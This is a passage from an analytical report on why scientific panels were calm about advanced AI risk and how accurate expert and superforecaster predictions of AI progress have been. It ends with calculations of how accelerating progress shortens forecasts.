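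Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, became more concerned about AI even though progress had not sped up. He told The New York Times that he had arrived at Asilomar "very optimistic about the future of A.I." and thinking that Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned about intelligent machines, were far off in their predictions. The weekend meeting made him want to speak out, particularly about how much personal data organizations were collecting.

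### Members who did not

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, was also at Asilomar. In a 2017 essay for Project Syndicate, she described the rise of deep learning and its victory at Go, then told people who expected a singularity to "dream on". She wrote that AGI was "still a pipe dream" because it was "simply too difficult to master". She thought it might come one day, but not in the foreseeable future.

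Boden argued that AGI was too difficult, so the advances she listed did not shake her view. They should have if she had based it on slow progress. She did not say in the essay exactly what made AGI too difficult, so it is hard to know what would have changed her mind. She did worry about AI's effects on privacy and jobs, about autonomous weapons and, above all, about machines that would keep elderly people company and offer them "literally meaningless" sympathy.

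Oren Etzioni may be a clearer example, because he had openly argued from slow progress in about 2015. Four years later he sat on a conference panel responding to a talk by Kurzweil. Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* (2019) summarized the panelists as holding that AI's achievements were revolutionary in size but limited in scope. If Etzioni agreed, he had kept his conclusion but changed his reason for it, which would suggest that slow progress had never been essential to it. But the summary describes the panel as a whole, and it comes from a site that is skeptical about thinking machines.

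Rodney Brooks, a member of the 2016 panel, was reassured for a different reason. He argued that "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines" would appear long before any superintelligent and hostile one, and that merely grumpy or annoying machines would appear before those. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted this with approval in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), where he also regretted having signed the extinction statement. Brooks's argument requires progress in small, visible steps, but not slow progress. Speed still matters, because annoying machines are a useful warning only if they arrive well before the dangerous ones.

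These cases suggest that pace influenced some experts a good deal and others hardly at all. They also suggest that experts who changed their minds had mostly been wrong about when human-level AI would arrive, since the whole 2009 panel already accepted that it was possible. Ray Perrault, who co-chairs the AI Index and has worked in the field since the 1970s, gave a similar account of his own reaction to SRI (2026), the research institute where he works. He said researchers had long recognized that AI could change the world, but the pace of recent years "isn't something we could have anticipated".

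### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists might also understate dangers however fast events move. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that climate scientists do this, although critics often accuse them of alarmism. They argued that scientists value restraint, skepticism and a cool head, and so ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than a mild one, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama".

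Brysse and colleagues claimed that scientists' errors lean toward the less frightening side, because a scientist who raises a false alarm usually suffers for it sooner than one who fails to raise a real one. This is a stronger claim than that scientists are cautious, since a scientist who merely disliked being wrong, or who stayed close to accepted figures, would guess too low about as often as too high.

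Their main evidence came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise an average of less than 2 millimeters a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose 3.3 millimeters a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than in the models. But temperatures were roughly in line with the projections, and the IPCC had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise in its first report.

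The IPCC's 2007 report shows how such an error can arise. New observations had shown that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models could reproduce. The writers considered giving rough estimates from simpler methods, or calling their figure a probable minimum. Instead they assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant, and projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100, with a caveat. Soon afterward, individual scientists published estimates of up to two meters. Several of the report's writers said in interviews that they had made the best judgment they could at the time. Brysse and colleagues thought the case showed that the bias may be stronger in groups writing an assessment than in scientists working alone.

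They also described how scientists can be criticized for sounding an alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was right, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

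The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called these examples "weak tea". He thought they showed a preference for what scientists can calculate rather than a dislike of drama. He also pointed out that some scientists had confidently predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by little more than extending a curve. A reader signing as Stefan replied that such people were exceptions, that colleagues ridicule anyone who takes a bold position, and that consensus writing pulls a text toward "the lowest common denominator".

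The evidence is weaker than it looks because the underestimates were not independent. Part of the error about sea level came from the error about ice, and several of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues relied on used overlapping data. Schmidt's explanation fits the ice-sheet case at least as well as theirs. It also fits AI, because nobody in 2009 could calculate anything about an intelligence explosion. A panel that trusted only what it could calculate would have set the idea aside even if it had no fear of drama.

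### Does it carry over to AI?

AI panels also sometimes made predictions that were far too bold. The 2016 panel expected self-driving transport to be commonplace soon, a prediction that people who avoided dramatic claims would be unlikely to have made.

A defender could answer that the thesis concerns only alarming predictions, and this was a hopeful one. The AAAI panel's interim report fits this reading. The chairs recorded "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI's influence and expected researchers to lead numerous innovations over the next several decades, but were skeptical about loss of control. However, people who build a technology tend to be hopeful about it, which would produce the same pattern. Climate scientists have no such attachment to a warmer climate, so the two fields are only loosely comparable.

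The panels were also willing to alarm people about some things. The 2016 panel thought AI was about to replace truck drivers. The 2021 panel warned that AI could become "a tool for fascism". Even in 2009, according to The New York Times, the researchers agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. So a general dislike of drama doesn't explain why the panels were restrained about superintelligence and loss of control in particular.

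### Who was in the room

The panels may have been calm because of who sat on them. If so, other experts who had seen the same slow progress should have reached different conclusions, and some did. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* (destinyland, February 2010) reported a poll in which seven of 21 AI experts expected AI to do work worthy of a Nobel Prize within 20 years. Five expected superhuman intelligence to come with it. The shortest estimate anyone reported from the AAAI panel for human-level AI was 20 years.

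The experts in the poll had attended a conference on AGI, so they were as likely to lean toward early dates as a panel of mainstream researchers was to lean toward late ones. The pace of the field was the same for both groups, so it can't explain why their dates differed.

The makeup of the panels explains less about the later reports. JASON's members were mostly not AI researchers, and they were as unimpressed by AGI as the AI specialists on the 2016 panel. But they relied on briefings from people in the field, so their view was not fully independent.

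### Writing by consensus

A text that many people must accept tends to leave out extreme views. Suppose that 20 members of a panel of 25 see a 1% chance of a disaster and the other five see a 20% chance. The average is 4.8%, but a statement that most members would readily sign would put the chance close to 1%. In 2009, the members' own views were more varied than the joint text, as we would expect if this had happened. Their estimates ranged from 20 to 1,000 years, and one subgroup chair thought machines would certainly improve themselves, but the joint text described "overall skepticism".

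Two statements from the years after ChatGPT make a better test, because some of the same people signed both. Nineteen past, present and incoming presidents of AAAI published a joint letter during Francesca Rossi's presidency, which ran from 2022 to 2024. Seven of them had served on the 2009 panel, including Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Mitchell. The signatories offered what they called "a balanced perspective" and listed errors, bias, threats to privacy, criminal uses and effects on jobs. The letter, which is on AAAI's website, does not mention extinction or loss of control. Yet Horvitz and Selman also signed the one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

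Hardly anyone thought AI was moving slowly by then, so slow progress can't explain why the presidents' letter was so mild. The presidents did want more work on longer-term effects, and leaving out extinction doesn't mean they denied the risk. Still, the letter's tone stayed close to that of 2009 even though the pace of progress had changed completely, which suggests that some of the calm in 2009 came from the way learned societies write joint texts.

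Consensus writing can't be the whole explanation, because it smooths out differences among opinions the members already hold. If most of the 2009 panel had been badly worried, the same process would have produced a report that reflected their worry. A joint report can also include disagreement, as the *International AI Safety Report* did by setting out three opposing views on loss of control.

### The shadow of science fiction

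A reaction against science fiction best fits the pattern of which dangers the panels were calm about. If experts were reacting to films, they should have been most dismissive of dangers that appear in films, even when other dangers were just as speculative. The 2009 panel wanted research on malware that nobody had yet seen but was skeptical about machines escaping control. Campbell reported that it also considered whether the internet was about to become self-aware and concluded that it was not.

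The subject was already associated with fiction when the panel took it up. The panel's instructions, which AAAI still publishes, mention popular movies with "attention-catching plots" about losing control of machines. Hibbard read the interim report as an attempt to calm fears that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had raised. Horvitz told The New York Times that computer scientists would eventually have had to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines.

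Concern about public alarm was part of the reason for the reassurance. Paul Berg, looking back on the 1975 meeting, advised the AI researchers through the same newspaper to engage the public before opinions hardened, as they had over genetically modified food. But the panel is unlikely to have mainly wanted to soothe people, since it talked to reporters about killer robots and viruses that impersonate their victims. The record contains even less evidence that money was a motive. The 2016 panel feared that alarm would bring bad regulation and drive research underground, but this was more a concern about researchers' freedom to work than about funding.

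The members may simply have thought, correctly, that the claims in films had little evidence behind them. But a film's plot is not evidence for or against something happening, and the idea of an intelligence explosion came from I. J. Good in 1965, not from a film.

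## How accurate were expert forecasts of AI progress?

Experts repeatedly expected AI to take longer to master language, programming and mathematics than it did, and they expected too much of robots and self-driving cars. The scientific bodies' forecasts are hard to score because they rarely included a date or a probability, so the best available test comes from surveys and forecasting contests in which similar experts gave numbers.

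### How good a stand-in are the surveys?

Katja Grace led the surveys that come closest to polling the kind of people who sat on the panels. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Most respondents worked at universities. Respondents had typically spent only six years in the field, but neither seniority nor citation count predicted when they expected human-level AI, so a panel of eminent researchers would probably have given similar dates. Toby Walsh, who later served on two AI100 panels, put almost the same question to a wider range of experts. According to Grace and colleagues, the median dates he obtained were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to their own result.

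In other ways the surveys match the panels less closely. Grace's surveys began in 2016, so they can't be used to test the AAAI panel of 2009. Respondents answered alone in about 12 minutes, while panel members conferred for months and then signed a joint text. Oren Etzioni's poll reached people more like the panelists, but it let them choose only between broad time periods and didn't ask for probabilities.

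Nobody can score a forecast of AGI before AGI exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that people who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. It also reports no evidence on whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more. It cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had failed. So the surveys mainly test how well experts foresee particular advances, which is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of their AGI dates.

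### When would machines outdo people at everything?

Respondents to Grace's surveys estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. Some respondents instead estimated when machines could take over every occupation, which should mean nearly the same thing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of three rounds of the surveys.

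| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-3's release in 2020 had no comparable effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also produced a date of 2060. Some of its respondents had also answered in 2016, and their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to rule out chance. AI Impacts also warns that the 2019 survey worded its questions differently.

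Among the 2016 respondents, 67% said that machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only 10% said the opposite. They still put human-level AI 45 years away. Like the AI100 panel of the same year, they thought progress was rapid but gave distant dates, so perceived pace can't have determined those dates by itself.

The dates also depended on how the question was asked. In 2016, the answers about tasks and occupations were 77 years apart. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a given chance of success, and their even-odds date was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of success by a given year, and their even-odds date was 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift that made headlines. The shift was probably still real, since even 34 years was less than the 37 that the 2022 survey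 had found with both kinds of question combined.

Only one of these forecasts for all tasks has reached its date. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025. That didn't happen, which was the outcome they considered much more likely. The dates of 2047 and 2061 could both still prove too early or too late.

### Thirty-two milestones

The same surveys include questions that better test the accuracy of forecasts. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

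Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 by February 2023, when the experts' answers implied about nine. He measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given to each event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take half as long again, and 0.29 if they had expected progress to be that much faster. So they leaned neither way overall, but they did only slightly better than someone who answered 50% to everything. Levermore thought that his method of rounding their answers made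 them look a little worse than they were.

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted six milestones that came earlier than the experts' median date and six that came later, and called the overall result "just right". He was particularly impressed that the experts had expected AI to write good high-school history essays in 2023. But that date comes only from the respondents whom Grace asked to name a year. The published forecast, which averages the answers to both wordings of the question, was 2026. Levermore thought that AI had not yet reached this milestone in February 2023. The forecast can therefore be judged exact, three years too late or undecided, depending on which wording is used and who decides whether AI has reached the milestone.

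AI progressed faster than the experts expected at generating text and writing code, and slower at playing games and controlling robots, a difference the average hides. Five of the six milestones in Alexander's list that AI reached early involved language or code, such as transcribing speech or answering open-ended questions. The overdue milestones included folding laundry and beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which the experts had been 90% sure AI would manage by then.

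The forecasts were therefore "about right" on average, but the two kinds of error don't cancel when judging risk. Skill at language and code made general-purpose AI possible, and the delay in laundry robots gave governments no extra time to prepare for it.

The 2022 survey did much worse. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than its respondents had expected and none came later. This overstates how poor the forecasts were, because he was writing in 2023, before any of the respondents' median dates had passed, so no milestone could yet have been late. Some of the nine questions were also odd. For example, AI had already won at professional poker in 2019, so respondents may have assumed that the poker question meant something harder.

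Two other facts are harder to explain away. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents had also given eight of the nine early milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as soon as they did. If their probabilities had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early.

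The longest-range forecasts in the 2016 survey have been the least accurate. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. They expected it to routinely prove publishable theorems of its own choosing in about 2059. The proofs of 2026 came some thirty years before that. Whether AI yet does all of this "routinely" is debatable, but the forecast was far too slow either way.

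More recent respondents had not fully corrected the error. In 2023 they predicted that AI would take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved three years later.

### The persuasion tournament

Researchers who publish on AI are not trained forecasters, and people with a proven record might have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the largest test of this. In 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting world events. They made forecasts,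 then tried to change each other's minds.

By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | What it involved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics contests | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
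| Score on QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters were further off than the experts on every line. Their skill at predicting elections and wars apparently did not help them predict AI benchmark results, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

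The table is better evidence of one large underestimate than of four, because the four results were not independent. A model that reasons better will tend to score higher on all these tests at once. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about one in 32,000, that all four would occur. The experts' forecasts would have implied about one in 500. If the four results could only have occurred together, the chance could have been as high as that of the least likely one, which is one in 43 for the superforecasters and one in 12 for the experts. The right figures lie somewhere between these extremes.

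Forecasters had underestimated progress on two of the four benchmarks before. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, recounts a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best model would score about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50% and 68%. The tournament's errors on these benchmarks partly repeat that earlier one, but they are still informative because its participants made their forecasts when evidence of the first error was becoming available.

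Steinhardt learned from this error. In 2022 he made new predictions for the following July, and both results fell near the middle of the range he gave. His success shows that people could correct the error, at least over a single year.

Discussion between the experts and the superforecasters didn't always improve their forecasts. Participants predicted the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030, and both groups ended up at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this much too low and predicted that runs would pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's report noted that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. This is only one question, but it shows how trying to reach agreement can lead a group's better-informed members to a worse answer.

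The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have predicted the AI benchmarks very poorly.

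The tournament found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on existential risk. It could have missed a weak relationship, because there were only 38 questions and few were about AI. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who predicted AI progress accurately are also right about its dangers.

### Benchmarks and the wider world

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. On average, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market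 value of technology companies, though this could have been due to chance.

The study cautions against concluding that AI improves faster than people expect but matters less than they expect, because some of the other measures have little to do with AI. One set of questions was about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared.

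A later survey supports only half of that conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group, checked what 421 people had predicted for the end of 2025. They were a very bullish group rather than typical experts. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and social media accounts on AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but they underestimated the revenue of three leading AI companies, the most direct measure of commercial importance, by almost half.

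The forecasters were less accurate about danger than about benchmarks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. That increase is weak evidence of bias, because it was a single event and they had given it a substantial chance. OpenAI also raised its ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy, and the forecasters had put the chances of those increases at 60% and 65%.

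The one-year horizon probably made these forecasts easier. Enthusiasm doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because forecasters in the group who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

Some enthusiasts have expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described, a figure they later raised to 75%. But by November, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called this degree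 of acceleration "very unexpected" and calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had overestimated it slightly. He thought a good rule would have been to assume that whatever the heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months. The company heads' record is more notable because they have an interest in promising a lot, but 18 months is a short time for judging forecasters.

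### The people a government would ask

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which may be the best modern stand-in for a scientific body. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) chose its 339 experts from among the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. The panel includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Each month they give numerical forecasts and explain their reasons.

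In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three. The advance was smaller than it looks from the percentages, but the median expert had expected it to take five years.

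*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a similar case from the spring of 2026. The panel predicted the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by December. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

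In mathematics, the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems might take a doctoral student several days. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that an OpenAI model scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier in September 2026, so AI has almost certainly passed 75% on the first three.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Many who gave low numbers argued that such problems demand "deep conceptual breakthroughs", or that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 counts against the first argument. The second was a sensible use of past experience, but it assumed that the rate of discovery would stay about the same.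 Others pointed out that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so they may have been predicting an official decision rather than a proof. The Riemann proof alone might mean only that the experts were unlucky, but there were other underestimates of the same kind.

LEAP's experts may be too optimistic about driverless cars, though it is too early to tell. Their median forecast is that driverless vehicles will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster argues that even 7% by 2027 is a lot, because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

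The panel expects AGI later than headlines suggest. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050, but that assumes AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel sees a 20% chance that it won't. Adjusting for that chance gives about a 40% probability of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% somewhere between those years.

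### Which errors recur?

The table brings together forecasts with a reasonably clear outcome. "Too slow" means that progress was faster than the forecasters expected.

| Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 panel, 2016 | Self-driving transport will soon be commonplace | Still a small share of trips in 2026 | Too fast |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | AI folds laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022 | Not achieved by early 2023 | Too fast |
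| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | AI routinely proves publishable theorems by about 2059 | Largely achieved in 2026 | Too slow |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 50% | Too slow |
| Metaculus users, to 2023 | Growth in supercomputing and research papers | Lower than forecast | Too fast |
| Epoch AI's sample, for 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | Close |
| Same | 1.1 on RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.13 | Close |
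| Same | 88% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Same | 60% on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Same | 62% on Cybench (cybersecurity) | 82% | Too slow |
| Same | $16 billion in annualized revenue for three AI companies | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Same | 2% of Americans most concerned about technology | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) by the end of 2030 | Reached soon after the survey closed | Too slow |
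| LEAP experts, 2026 | Software tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Probably too slow |

Forecasters have most clearly underestimated what AI can do with text, code and mathematics. Different groups made this error in 2016, 2021, 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. This repetition is stronger evidence of bias than the number of benchmarks, because each group could have learned from the previous group's mistakes. The bias is not universal, since the forecasts for 2025 were mostly close and one was too high. People who write about forecasting also tend to publicize surprises, so the misses may get more attention than the many questions with unremarkable outcomes.

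Machines that act in the physical world arrived later than forecast, but there is less evidence for this, mainly from a few forecasts made in 2016. Most later forecasting questions about robots and cars have not been resolved yet. Forecasts about society were not consistently too high or too low, since they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Cleo Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that people who predicted AI's abilities well have a worse record on politics, economics and culture, which increasingly shape AI's effects on the world.

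A general rule that experts underestimate AI progress would therefore have misled a reader of the AI100 report in 2016. It would have improved the report's view of general-purpose AI but made its forecast about cars even worse. Nobody could have known at the time which way to adjust, because the field's best-known failed predictions had been too optimistic. LEAP's experts had less excuse in late 2025, because forecasters had by then underestimated progress on benchmarks in at least two contests, and the institute running the panel had published the results of one that September.

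## Why can recent pace be a poor guide to future pace?

Recent pace is a poor guide to future pace when the causes of progress are changing, and people can easily miss this if they have only an impression of the pace. A measured trend is a better basis for extrapolation because people can check the measurements and see when the trend stops holding. But measured trends change too, and some of the most closely watched ones in AI did between 2024 and 2026.

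### Five percent in twenty years

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA until 1993, tried to quantify how fast researchers felt the field was moving. In *AI Progress Estimate*, written after a 2012 conference on reasoning under uncertainty, he guessed that the research areas he knew had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He concluded that at that rate human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

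Hanson kept asking researchers until 2017, and most of those who gave a figure said 10% or less. Margaret Boden, who had sat on AAAI's 2009 panel, said 5%. Francesca Rossi, later AAAI's president, said 10% and thought her own area was slowing down.

If a field covers 5% of the distance to its goal in 20 years, the remaining 95% will take 380 years at the same speed (95/5 × 20). If it covers 10% in those 20 years, the rest will take 180 years.

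The answer changes enormously if the speed has been rising. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the distance covered per year, *t* years from today, and suppose that it doubles every *D* years from a present value of *r*₀:

*r*(*t*) = *r*₀ · 2^(*t*/*D*)

Adding up the past 20 years gives the 5% already covered, and adding up the next *T* years has to give the remaining 95%:

∫ from −20 to 0 of *r*(*t*) d*t* = (*r*₀*D*/ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−20/*D*)) = 0.05

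∫ from 0 to *T* of *r*(*t*) d*t* = (*r*₀*D*/ln 2) · (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) = 0.95

Dividing the second line by the first removes *r*₀, and solving for *T* gives

*T* = *D* · log₂(1 + 19 · (1 − 2^(−20/*D*)))

With a doubling every five years, *T* is 5 × log₂(18.8), or about 21 years.

| Assumed change in speed | Speed today compared with 20 years ago | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same | 380 |
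| Doubles every 20 years | 2 times | 68 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 4 times | 39 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 16 times | 21 |

The doubling is an assumption, and the early replies don't support the fastest version. If speed had doubled every five years, more than half of the twenty years' progress would have come in the last five, and researchers would surely have noticed. A 20-year doubling is a bigger problem for Hanson's method. It would have put 41% of the progress in the first decade and 59% in the second, a difference few people could notice when looking back over a career. Yet that rate of doubling cuts the remaining time from 380 years to 68. The absence of noticeable acceleration is therefore far too weak a finding to support a forecast of centuries.

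Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that experts who named a date put human-level AI only 30 or 40 years away, which clashed with what researchers had told Hanson. Both answers would be true if the speed of progress doubled about every ten years. Grace suggested, among other explanations, that Hanson's small sample might have come from slow areas or included people who were hard to impress. Open Philanthropy described the sample as people Hanson "happened to ask about AI progress". *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), by AI Impacts, extrapolated the replies at a constant rate and got 372 years from Hanson's survey but 36 from the larger 2016 survey. The method's answer therefore depends too heavily on who is asked to be reliable.

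There is also no agreed scale for measuring 5%. A researcher can remember what programs could do twenty years ago, but the share covered since then depends on how much difficulty remains, and nobody knew that.

In 2015 and 2016 three more people gave Hanson figures of 5 or 10%, for data analysis, language and robotics, and all three said progress had begun to accelerate within the previous five years. At a constant rate, the 20% that the language researcher Claire Cardie reported in 2013 would have meant another 80 years of work, but ChatGPT appeared nine years after her reply. The most pessimistic answers about robots have held up much better. The roboticist Aaron Dollar thought that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way, and robots still fail at most household tasks.

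### Why a slow field can speed up

Progress often depends on money and computing power, which can grow quickly even while researchers' own work changes little. According to Bart Selman, neural networks disappointed people until there was enough computing power and data.

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

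An industry's growth can accelerate even if no company in it speeds up. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, and another earns $1 billion and multiplies its revenue by ten every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Hanson's survey was vulnerable to the same effect, because an average over many research areas hides a small one that is growing fast, and neural networks were a small part of AI in 2012.

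By the same reasoning, progress could also slow. Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever, and the 2026 AI100 panel thought shortages were already beginning to matter. If progress has come from growing inputs, a trend that looks steady could slow soon after growth in those inputs does.

A second reason is that a system may improve a great deal before it is good enough to use. People who have to correct one word in five when they dictate a letter would rather type it. Halving the errors is a real technical advance, but most of them would probably still type. Once the program gets 49 words in 50 right, dictation is faster, and millions of people may start using it within a year. Peter Norvig, a researcher at Google, told Hanson in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. Someone who judged the pace by what the public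 was using would have seen almost no progress for most of that time.

Some tests hide progress because they give credit only for complete success. If a task has *n* steps and a system gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. On a 50-step task, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.5% of attempts. At 95% it completes 8%, and at 99% it completes 61%. Most of the improvement on individual steps therefore happens while the score is near zero.

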